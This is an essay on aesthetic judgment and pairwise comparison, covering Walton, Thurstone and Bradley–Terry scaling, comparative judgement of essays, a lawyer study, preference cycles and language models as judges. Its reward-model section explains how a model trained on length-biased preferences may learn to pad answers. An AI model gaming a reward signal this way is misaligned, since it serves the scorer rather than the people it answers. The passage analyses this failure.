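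Moore rejected the stronger holist claim that a part has no meaning apart from its whole, a view he blamed on Hegel's influence. He argued that to call something part of a whole, people must be able to think of it separately. A reader can still describe a page that has no value of its own. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt even on Moore's weaker principle, but the example of the four kinds of story doesn't depend on that principle, only on a magazine whose readers care about the match.

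### Walton's categories

A complete list of what people can see in a work may still leave out something that affects its aesthetic qualities. In "Categories of Art" (1970), the philosopher Kendall Walton imagines a society that has no paintings but has "guernicas", works with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* on surfaces that stand out from the wall like relief maps. People there would take the colours and shapes for granted and be struck by how flat Picasso's version is. In the passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020), Walton suggests that it would seem cold, lifeless or restful to them, whereas people used to paintings ignore the flatness and find it violent and dynamic.

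Walton makes the psychological claim that the qualities people perceive in a work depend on the category in which they perceive it. He also concludes that a work really has the qualities it appears to have when perceived in its correct category. Painting is the correct category for *Guernica* because Picasso intended it as a painting and his society already had that category, so the work really is violent. The other society is mistaken, although its members see every patch of colour accurately.

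In the formula, the category would be one more variable, one that interacts with many of the others and that nobody can identify from the work's surface alone. Someone can often tell a judge the category in a word. A deadpan account of raising the dead may be chilling in a horror story and funny in a parody, so a reader who sees one page without knowing the genre may get the tone of every sentence wrong. But a label may not be enough. Walton says that examining a work can't by itself reveal how to perceive it correctly, "nor how to perceive it that way", and somebody who has never looked at paintings won't gain that ability from the word "painting". In the full title of *Aesthetic Properties*, a later reply to his critics, Walton calls these properties "context dependent and perceptual", so a judge who knows the context still has to look at the work.

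### What a judge could learn from reports

The British philosopher Richard Wollheim made a principle of this need to look. His acquaintance principle holds that judgments of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects", and that people can't pass them on except within very narrow limits. According to the International Lexicon of Aesthetics' *Acquaintance Principle*, Michael Tanner later extended the principle from value to aesthetic properties. Taken strictly, the principle would mean that a judge who receives only messages about a story can't judge it, however good the messages are.

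Few philosophers take the acquaintance principle so strictly, since a good photograph can reveal a lot about a painting. Sauchelli, in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, defends a version of it against the objection that some conceptual art is an exception. Hopkins finds it ambiguous between two different positions. How controversial the principle is also depends on what "judgment" means. If it means appreciation, the principle is hardly controversial, because nobody thinks that a report can replace the experience of a work. If it means belief, philosophers disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) describes the dispute as one between pessimists, who deny that people may form aesthetic beliefs solely on someone else's word, and optimists, who think that they sometimes may.

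The pessimists' case relies largely on examples. It seems odd to say "*Guernica* is harrowing" without having seen it, or to become confident that *Citizen Kane* is excellent only because the editor of a film magazine says so. One explanation uses Sibley's claim that no law connects features with beauty. If so, each thing is beautiful in its own way, and a person who has not seen it can't fully understand the statement that it is beautiful. Malcolm Budd answers that people understand "this is green" without having seen the particular shade. His answer seems right for beliefs. Optimists can add that people pay to see films because friends recommend them, and readily believe that some lost works were beautiful.

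Other pessimists accept that reports can give knowledge but think that relying on them misses the point of art. C. Thi Nguyen compares this to taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon. This objection matters to someone choosing how to spend an evening at a gallery, but much less to a magazine that has to fill an issue. A more practical worry is that the listener often can't tell whether the speaker has good taste. If the listener later sees the work and agrees, this shows only that the two share a taste, though that would be enough for a magazine that wants judgments matching its own editor's taste.

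How much a judge can learn from reports depends on what they describe. From "half of it is dialogue" and "it has a first-person narrator", the judge can rule out some qualities and guess at others, like Sibley's man without taste. The judge learns more from a report such as "the voice is lifeless", because a reader with taste has already judged the quality from the words. Sibley allows that one aesthetic description may occasionally be enough to establish another. Johnson's dictionary, for example, defines "handsome" as "beautiful with dignity". Sibley's argument is therefore much more damaging to questions that can be answered without taste than to short questions put to people who have it. But readers who see only single pages cannot report a story's unity or its payoff.

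Such a judge also has trouble catching errors. Sibley points out that if we told his man without taste that a thing was delicate when it wasn't, and made up an explanation, he would have no way to notice. But if we falsely told him that somebody was intelligent, he could often find something in our explanation that didn't fit.

A critic's explanations are useful mainly to people who can check them against the work. Nanay, in *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, asks why anyone should read film critics if nothing they write can justify the reader's own judgment. Sibley's account of criticism suggests that critics try to get other people to see what they see. They do this by pointing out flecks of colour, comparing a picture with a Rembrandt, repeating themselves and gesturing. Like Carlson's circles on the chick pictures, a remark such as "Notice how much darker he has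 made the central figure" helps only people who have the picture in front of them.

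## How pairwise comparisons are turned into a scale of quality

Judges who compare whole works always have those works in front of them. A single comparison provides little information because editors change their minds and disagree with one another, but enough comparisons can give every story a score.

### Why compare instead of rating

Two editors who agree about a story may still give it a six and an eight, because one is strict and the other generous. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) warn in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* that ratings can be unreliable for this reason. Comparing two stories avoids the problem because, as the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt puts it, "the judge's standard cancels out" (quoted in Kimbell, 2021, *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*). A strict editor who finds both stories poor and a generous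 one who likes both can still agree on which is better.

The method goes back to the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, credit him with the observation that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at scoring one thing on its own. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting on several days won't always choose the same one, because the impression each sample makes varies around its most common value. A generous mood may raise both impressions but leave the difference between them much the same.

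Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure distance. If a judge prefers sample 1 to sample 2 in 99 comparisons out of 100, the two are far apart in quality, and if the figure is 55 they are close. His law is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two samples on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the impressions they make, and r is the correlation between those impressions. x₁₂ is the proportion of wins converted to standard deviations on a normal curve, so 75% gives 0.67. In the simplest case, the impressions vary equally and independently, and the distance between the samples is 1.41 times x₁₂, in units of σ.

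Thurstone calls the scale "at best an artificial construct". If a judge always prefers the same one of two stories, the comparisons show their order but not the distance between them. Thurstone also extends the law from one judge to a group, provided the group is not split by prejudices for or against particular features. If half of a magazine's readers nearly always prefer the necromancer story with the apprentice, and the other half nearly always prefer the first-person account, the two stories get the same score, as would two stories that nobody could tell apart.

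### The Bradley–Terry model

Most researchers now use a similar formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each object *i* a score θᵢ and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* to

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

The odds that story *i* beats story *j* are exp(θᵢ − θⱼ), where θ is a story's score. Two stories with equal scores each win half the time, and each extra point multiplies a story's odds of winning by about 2.7.

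If story A beats story B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and their scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. If B also beats C 75% of the time, C scores about 1.1 points below B. Adding the score differences multiplies the odds, so A should beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, close to the 91% predicted by Thurstone's simplest case.

The model assumes that one number per story is enough to predict how often it beats each of the others, and that prediction can fail. If A beats C only 60% of the time, no three scores can reproduce all three percentages. If C usually beats A, the preferences form a cycle, which no scores can represent.

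A computer finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With these scores, each story's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The scores are fairer than a count of wins when some stories have faced stronger opponents than others.

The scores are only relative, since adding five points to all of them changes no prediction. A ranking of 22 unpublishable stories therefore looks like any other ranking. A magazine that wants to know whether the top-ranked submission is worth printing could include a few stories it has already published and see which submissions score above them.

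### How many comparisons a ranking needs

Twenty-two stories form 231 pairs. An editor who never contradicted themselves would not have to judge them all, because if they preferred A to B and B to C, they would also prefer A to C. But the stories have 22! possible orders, slightly fewer than 2⁷⁰, and each comparison has only two possible outcomes, so even this editor might need 70 comparisons.

Real judges need more, and how many more depends on how reliable the scores have to be. One way to measure reliability is to divide the judges into two random groups, calculate scores from each group's comparisons and correlate the two sets. A more common measure is scale separation reliability:

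reliability = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD² is the variance of the scores, and MSE is the average squared error that the model estimates for them. The result is close to 1 when the stories differ by much more than the error in their scores.

Kinnear and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of 49 educational assessments, which found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Each comparison counts for both pieces, so 22 stories would need 110 to 154 comparisons to reach 0.70 and 286 to 407 to reach 0.90. Reaching 0.90 would require judges to repeat some pairs. Leaving pairs out saves the most work in large collections. A thousand essays form 499,500 pairs, but 14 comparisons per essay come to only 7,000.

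Kinnear and colleagues conclude from 101 datasets in several disciplines that ten comparisons per item are generally enough, although they want researchers to aim for a reliability of 0.8 rather than the usual 0.7. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (2022) recommends 41, based on simulations. Much of the disagreement comes from their different aims, since a ranking can be usable well before anyone can say exactly how reliable it is.

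### Marking essays by comparison

Schools and exam boards have tried pairwise comparison as a replacement for marking. *Comparative judgement for assessment* (Pollitt, 2012) presents this as a return to older practice, because marking is only a little over two centuries old and arose to cope with growing numbers of students. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports Pollitt's objection that adding up many "micro-judgements" tends to improve reliability at the expense of validity. Markers may agree closely on a total that doesn't measure what people value in the work.

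Kimbell describes a large trial in which 28 judges, mostly teachers, compared 357 portfolios from 17 English and Welsh schools. Each portfolio held seven hours of design work, including drawings, video and text. The judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs. One judge said the method worked well for projects that are better than any of their parts, which is close to Moore's idea of an organic whole.

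The adaptive software in this trial used earlier results to choose the next pair. In the first four rounds, it paired portfolios with equal scores, as some chess tournaments pair players. After that, it looked for portfolios about 0.67 points apart, so that the stronger one had odds of about 2 to 1 of winning. A comparison provides information in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that one portfolio wins, so it is most informative when *p* is 50%. At odds of 2 to 1, a comparison still provides about 90% of the maximum information and is easier for the judge. Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.95, which is 1 − 1/4.45², because the spread of the scores was 4.45 times their typical error.

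Adaptive pairing can make this reliability figure too high. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, obtained values above 0.8 from random data. If every judge tossed a coin, one essay in sixteen would still win its first four comparisons. The software then mostly pairs lucky essays with each other, so it collects few comparisons that would show they are no better than the rest. These chance wins spread the model's scores too widely, which raises SD² and with it the reliability.

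Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same problem with real English essays. Adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.97, but the figure fell to 0.82 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other. A separate study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of only 0.70, yet its scores agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks. Kimbell reports another case in which two teams ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays with a reliability of 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64.

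Pollitt's 0.95 came from the original algorithm, so it may be too high as well. But the inflation is worst in early rounds and with inexperienced judges, and his judges were familiar with the work and completed 17 rounds. The developers later widened the gap between paired portfolios and set a minimum number of rounds. Bramley told Kimbell that these changes were sensible but asked whether adaptive pairing is worth the trouble. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), concerns about inflation led No More Marking, the largest platform for such comparisons, to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme.

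Even an accurate reliability figure does not show why comparisons work. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), studied 150 English exam essays that one group of examiners had compared in random pairs and 17 other examiners had marked in the traditional way. They replaced each real comparison with an artificial one, won by the essay that a particular examiner had given the higher mark. The artificial comparisons predicted the pupils' results in other English assessments about as well as the real ones. The benefit therefore came from collecting about 13 judgments per essay and combining them with a statistical model, rather than from putting two essays side by side.

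Comparing took about as much examiner time as having three people mark each essay, but it predicted the other results only about as well as having two. The comparison scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the average of the 17 marks, close to the maximum that their own unreliability allowed. At least for these school essays, there is little sign that comparing whole essays captured a quality that marking missed.

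### Lawyers who compared and lawyers who scored

The legal experiment by Yang and colleagues gave a very different result. It used 30 tasks of the kind large American law firms handle, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or revising a clause in a client's favour. For each task, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote versions at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The levels came from instructions about six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance.

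Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience then judged the results. On each task they took, they either compared all three pairs of versions or scored each version with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. The rubrics had between 2 and 26 criteria and deducted points for faults such as invented facts. The study collected 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
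|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the version meant to be better | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks that ranked good above intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks that ranked excellent above good | 83% | 53% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The win rate is based on single judgments, with tied rubric scores counting as half. The rank correlation is based on the order of the versions in each task after all the lawyers' judgments are pooled, using the Bradley–Terry model for the comparisons and average scores for the rubrics. Pooling explains much of the difference between the two measures. About 17 lawyers compared the versions of each task. If each is right two times in three, independently of the others, a majority of 17 is right about 92% of the time. Pooling helps much less if the rubric doesn't capture the difference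 between versions, because everyone who uses it then makes the same mistake. Versions from different levels earned exactly the same points on a criterion in about three-quarters of cases.

Differences in how strictly lawyers score can't explain why the rubrics did worse, since every lawyer who used a rubric on a task scored all three versions. The results fit better with the simple explanation that comparing is easier than with the idea that comparisons let lawyers use tacit knowledge the rubrics leave out. If tacit knowledge were the reason, the most experienced lawyers should have benefited most from comparisons. But lawyers with four to seven years of practice had win rates of 74.3% with comparisons and 55.5% with rubrics, while those with at least 20 years had 55.7% and 50.6%. This is weak evidence, because only seven lawyers were in the most experienced group.

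A more serious problem is that the better versions were also longer. The typical excellent version had twice as many words as the intermediate one, and a judge who always picked the longer text would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, after the model had rewritten the weaker version to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent version's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

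They separate the effect of length, L, from everything else, Q, by assuming that the rewriting only reversed the sign of L:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. About two-thirds of the excellent version's advantage over chance is therefore associated with length, and at equal length it would have won about 57% of the time. That is a little above the rubrics' 54.2%, but the rubrics were applied to versions of the original lengths and might also have done worse at equal length. This doesn't show that the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal analysis may cover more of what matters and the rewriting may have improved the weaker version in other ways. Benton and Gallacher found no sign that comparing school essays favoured length more than marking them did.

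The intended order is also an uncertain standard, because it only reflects what the model was told to write, and nobody independently established that each excellent text was better. The instructions also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real brief may be thorough but unclear. Yang and colleagues did test texts with mixed qualities, and comparisons still did better, but only with the language model GPT-5.4 as the judge.

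The study also tested only the rubrics that came with the tasks. In the five rubrics examined closely, 80% of the items concerned one of the six qualities, and most of those concerned completeness. A rubric with more questions about judgment and nuance might do better, so the study shows only that these rubrics recovered the intended order badly.

### Reward models

Developers of language models use such comparisons to train reward models, which are usually neural networks that give each response a score *r*. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the network so that the Bradley–Terry formula, with *r* in place of θ, makes their choices as probable as possible. For each pair, training reduces −log P(preferred response beats the other). This penalty is 0.29 if the network gave the preferred response a 75% chance and 1.39 if it gave it 25%. Comparative judgment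 scores only the essays that judges have seen, but a reward model calculates its score from the text, so it can also score responses that nobody has read. The developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. The comparisons don't include reasons, so when a lawyer prefers the longer of two memos, developers can't tell whether the lawyer preferred the extra length or the extra analysis. If the two nearly always go together, a reward model can predict the choices by learning to favour length, and a language model trained on its scores may learn to pad its answers. More comparisons of the same kind won't correct this. Developers need pairs in which the shorter memo has the better analysis, and they won't know to collect them unless they already suspect that the reward model favours length.

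## When aesthetic comparisons contradict one another

A Bradley–Terry ranking always puts the stories in a consistent order, even if the judges were inconsistent. Preferences are intransitive if someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can represent such a cycle. If an editor's comparisons contained many lasting cycles, there would be no ranking to rebuild, but cycles have several causes, and some can occur even when the editor's underlying preferences are transitive.

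### Three poems

Suppose an editor scores three poems from 1 to 3 on their sound, their imagery and their argument.

| | Sound | Image | Argument | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Poem B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Poem C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

In each pair, the editor picks the poem that wins on more criteria. B beats A on image and argument, A beats C on sound and image, and C beats B on sound and argument. The choices form a cycle because different criteria decide different pairs, even though the scores on each criterion are consistent and the editor never changes their mind.

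In a knockout, two poems meet first and the winner meets the third. If A and B start, B wins and then loses to C. If A and C start, A wins and then loses to B. If B and C start, C wins and then loses to A. The poem that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the schedule picks the winner.

The editor's rule ignores the size of each win. A beats B by two points on sound and loses by one point on each of the other criteria, so the differences cancel out. An editor who added up the scores would call all three poems equal. Adding scores can't produce a cycle, because a poem's total is the same whichever poem it is compared with.

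The table can also describe a disagreement among three editors who each care about only one criterion. The first ranks the poems A, C, B by sound, the second B, A, C by image, and the third C, B, A by argument. If they vote on each pair, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each time by two votes to one. This is the paradox described by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, in which majority preferences can be cyclic even though every voter has a consistent order.

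Noise alone can produce cycles too. A judge with a consistent scale might prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that the judge will prefer A to C 90% of the time. If the judge compares each pair once, the chance of a cycle is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10, or 5.6%, in one direction and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90, also 5.6%, in the other. About one in nine such sets of three will contain a cycle, compared with one in four for a judge who tosses coins. Repeating each comparison many times removes cycles of this kind, but it would not remove the cycle of an editor who counts criteria.

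### Tversky's gambles and college applicants

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce preference cycles that persist when people repeat the same choices. He designed five gambles, *a* to *e*. Gamble *a* offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, so *e* offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and choose the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, but to choose the better chance when they compared *a* with *e*.

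Tversky invited 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each then chose between each pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. The first participant chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%. Consistent preferences would then put *a* first and *e* last, but the participant chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and he found the departure from consistency statistically significant for five.

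His second experiment is closer to an editor's work. Students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky told them that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores weren't perfectly reliable. Among the 15 students he selected out of 36, choices were intransitive in about 31% of the sets of three applicants, compared with the 20% expected from noisy but consistent preferences. None of the 15 had noticed. One said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but called the rule reasonable once Tversky explained it.

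Many editors care most about voice, but small differences in voice are hard to be sure of. An editor might well pick the story with the better plot when the voices are similar, and the one with the better voice when the voices differ a lot. These choices can form a cycle. If each story in a chain has a slightly better voice and a slightly worse plot than the one before, the editor prefers each story to the next, but may prefer the last to the first because its voice is much better.

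Tversky also proved a general result about people who compare two options one feature at a time, decide how much each difference counts, and add up the results. With three or more features, their preferences are certain to be transitive only if every difference counts in strict proportion to its size. If a gap of two points counts for more or less than twice a gap of one, some options can form a cycle, even when the person ignores no information.

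Tversky suggested that people are more likely to compare options feature by feature when they see the features one after another, and to value each option as a whole when they see the options one after another. A scheme that asks which of two stories has the better voice, then which has the better plot, and then counts the answers therefore risks producing contradictory comparisons. Scoring each story separately avoids this risk.

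### Distinguishing a cycle from a change of mind

Tversky treated a preference as what a person chooses more than half the time. His test, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a person can fail this test without ever having intransitive preferences.

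Their example is a dissertation adviser who meets a student three times a week. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building each day and always chooses the nearer place. Her preferences are consistent on any given day, and only the combined record is cyclic, as in Condorcet's paradox with days in place of voters. An editor who cares about sound on one day, imagery on the next and argument on the third would produce the same percentages for the three poems.

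Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test, the triangle inequality. Whenever a person with a consistent order prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. If they prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, both preferences must hold at least 80% of the time, so they must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In general,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

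The adviser barely passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The editor who always counts criteria fails, because that editor always chooses B over A and A over C but never B over C, which gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

| Judge | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Has one scale with Bradley–Terry noise | Passes | Passes |
| Moves between several consistent orders | May fail | Passes |
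| Always counts the criteria each poem wins | Fails on the three poems | Fails on the three poems |

This test left little evidence of intransitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 sets of choices pooled across participants. Twelve violated the inequality, four of them significantly, about as many as chance would produce. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated it, but only one significantly, even though he had selected them for signs of intransitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated his experiment with 18 unselected students, adding a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Only two of the 54 results were significant violations, both from the same student.

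The new data also showed that counting cycles can be misleading. Each student's choices in one set of gambles contained 200 groups of three. Choosing by coin toss would make about 50 of these cyclic. The student who violated the inequality had 29 cycles in one set of gambles and 46 in another. Twelve results that did not significantly violate it had more than 29, and one had 55. A person who is nearly indifferent will produce many cycles by chance, particularly when the experimenter doesn't allow ties. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say they have no preference.

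Passing the test doesn't prove that someone has consistent preferences. If an editor's preferences formed one cycle half the time and the reverse cycle the other half, they would choose each poem in every pair 50% of the time and pass easily. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts the approach with an alternative and notes that the approach assumes a person draws a preference at random for every choice. That assumption may fail if an editor's mood lasts all afternoon. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's gambles and explain the choices with a model that allows people to be transitive or intransitive, depending on how they weigh differences. The dispute is therefore more about what cycles in people's majority choices mean than about whether they can occur.

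Few direct tests of this kind appear to have used paintings, music or prose. The main experiments use gambles, which have two clearly separate features, while a story has many features that readers may not separate. Tversky's result suggests that cycles can arise more easily among works with many features, but readers who respond to a story as a whole may not compare features as the result assumes.

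### What else is on the table

An editor often chooses from a shortlist instead of a pair. A context effect is a change in someone's preference between two objects caused by what else they see, or by what they saw before. Suppose story X scores 8 for voice and 4 for plot, Y scores 4 for voice and 8 for plot, and readers are evenly divided between them. Psychologists distinguish three effects of adding another story:

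- In the **attraction effect**, the new story resembles X but is worse in every respect, with 7 for voice and 3 for plot. Hardly anyone chooses it, but more people now choose X.
- In the **compromise effect**, the new story is more extreme, with 10 for voice and 2 for plot. X becomes the middle option and gains on Y.
- In the **similarity effect**, the new story is about as good as X and very like it. The two divide the readers who care about voice, so X might fall to 25% while Y stays at 50%.

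The attraction effect is the hardest to reconcile with a fixed scale, because adding a worse story should not increase the votes for a better one. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto discovered the effect with descriptions of consumer products. But Frederick, Lee and Baskin argued in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that it may be limited to products described entirely by numbers. They typically failed to find it when people tasted a drink, or when a photograph showed the quality of a hotel room. Yang and Lynn (2014) also mostly failed to produce the effect with pictures. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires people to notice that the extra option is worse, and that it shouldn't appear when people already have firm preferences.

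Both sides' arguments give some reason to expect a weak attraction effect among whole stories, because readers can seldom see at a glance that one story is worse than another in every respect, and many have strong tastes. The risk is greater for someone who chooses from a table of rubric scores, because the effect is best established for options described by numbers.

### What came before

Even when a judge sees one work at a time, the previous work may influence the rating. Kim, Burr and Alais (2019), in *Attraction to the recent past in aesthetic judgments*, showed each participant 40 paintings of scenery or still life, 20 times each in random orders. Participants rated the same painting higher after an attractive painting than after an unattractive one. This is assimilation, a shift towards the previous item, rather than contrast, a shift away from it. The effect was strongest when the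 two paintings were fairly close in attractiveness, and it appeared whether participants saw each painting for a second or a quarter of a second. In the University of Sydney's *Beauty in the biased eye of the beholder* (2019), Alais suggests that curators who build up to their best pieces may be using this effect.

The paintings may not have caused all of this, because participants answered by moving a slider and may have tended to leave it near its last position. Sadil, Cowell and Huber (2023), in *The push–pull of serial dependence effects*, found in other visual tasks that judgments moved towards the previous answer but away from the previous stimulus. They warn that researchers who analyse only one of these influences can mistake its direction. Alais, Rhodes and Van der Burg (2016), in *Serial Dependency in Face Attractiveness Perception*, mixed male and female faces and found assimilation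 only between consecutive faces of the same sex. A habit of leaving the slider alone should also have carried over between the sexes, so habit alone is a less likely explanation.

Order effects also occur when experts judge and careers depend on the result. *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* (Flôres and Ginsburgh, 1996) examined a Belgian contest that is among the most demanding for young pianists and violinists. It found that a musician's final rank depended on the day they played, especially in the piano contests. Those who appeared first were less likely to finish near the top, and those who played on the fifth day were more likely to. Differences in ability probably don't explain this, because the competition assigns the order at random, as *Expert opinion and compensation* (Ginsburgh and Van Ours, 2003) notes in its study of eleven competitions.

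Assimilation to the previous performer doesn't explain why the fifth day should be better than the first. Flôres and Ginsburgh partly blame how the competition is organised. Contestants have to play a newly commissioned piece, and the jury may come to like it more as they get to know it. They suggest that the jury hear it once or twice before the competition begins.

Pairwise comparison cancels out drift in the jury's standards, as it does a judge's strictness, provided that the jury hears both performances close together. Hearing one work still affects how the jury judges the other. Organisers can vary which work comes first so that order does not consistently favour particular works, but this turns the effect into noise, which can itself produce cycles.

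### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, which makes it easy to look for cycles in the judge's preferences. In the AlpacaEval test, the judge compares each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model, and the win rates determine the ranking. If the preferences are cyclic, the ranking depends on the baseline. Suppose a judge prefers poem B to A, A to C, and C to B. With A as the baseline, the order is B, A, C. With B it is C, B, A, and with C it is A, C, B.

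Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, on answers from sets of three models. They showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders, because language models often favour an answer for its position. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4% of the instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when the models were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 21% to 23% of the instructions whichever models it compared, not far below the 25% expected from coin tosses. Xu and colleagues suspect that it couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones and that most of its choices resulted from position and other biases.

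The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions. Among 20 models, GPT-4-Turbo never preferred model A to B, B to C and C to A overall. But the sizes of the win rates still didn't fit a single scale, and changing the baseline still changed the ranking.

Newer models have not always been more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports intransitive choices in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, although GPT-4o is the oldest of the three. Rewording the judge's instructions seems to help little. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that earlier researchers tried six versions of the prompt with limited success, and proposes changing the judge's training data instead.

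These percentages are counts of cycles, the measure that Regenwetter and colleagues warn against. A judge that compares many nearly equal answers will have a high count even if its scale is perfectly good. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) mentions that cycles in document search are more common when a document can be relevant in several valid ways, which is a less trivial cause. The three poems are likewise good in different ways. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that several hidden orders predict a language model's choices better than one, which is close to what Regenwetter and colleagues propose for people.

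### Rankings that allow for cycles

The simplest remedy is a round robin, in which every item is compared with every other, so the result doesn't depend on a schedule or baseline. The three poems each win once and lose once, so they tie, which describes the editor's choices more fairly than any of the three knockout results. Xu and colleagues ran a round robin among their 20 models and calculated Bradley–Terry scores from the results. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Adding a model to a list of 20 takes 20 new sets of comparisons in a full round robin. To reduce this to about five, Xu and colleagues also propose placing the new model by comparing it with models of similar strength.

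A round robin doesn't reveal how much the comparisons disagree. A method called HodgeRank, which *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced, divides the results into a part that fits a ranking and a part that goes round in circles. Suppose 12 judges prefer A to B by 8 votes to 4, B to C by 8 to 4, and A to C by 7 to 5. The margins are 4, 4 and 2. HodgeRank looks for scores *s* whose differences come as close as possible to the margins *m*, by minimising the sum of

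(mᵢⱼ − (sᵢ − sⱼ))²

over all pairs. When judges have compared every pair equally often, an item's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of items. A scores (4 + 2)/3 = 2, B scores (−4 + 4)/3 = 0, and C scores (−2 − 4)/3 = −2.

| | Observed margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B over C | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A over C | 2 | 4 | −2 |

The cyclic part pushes A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by two votes. To see how much the ranking explains, we can square the entries in each column and add them. The total is 36 for the observed margins and 24 for the ranking part, so the ranking explains two-thirds of the result. These votes contain no cycle, since A beats both of the others and B beats C, but HodgeRank still gives a cyclic part because A's lead over C is too small given A's lead over B and B's lead over C. For the three poems, all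 the scores are zero and the whole result is cyclic.

When judges skip some pairs, a third, "harmonic" part can appear. If they compare only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, their choices can form a cycle even though no three items have all been compared with one another. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes the harmonic part as an inconsistency that can't be resolved locally.

HodgeRank measures the cyclic part of the comparisons but can't separate its causes. With few votes, some of it will be noise, so a magazine would need to check whether the cycles persist when the judges compare the same stories again.

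Other models try to predict the cycles. One way is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry log odds and give each item two further numbers, *u* and *v*:

log odds that *i* beats *j* = θᵢ − θⱼ + (uᵢvⱼ − uⱼvᵢ)

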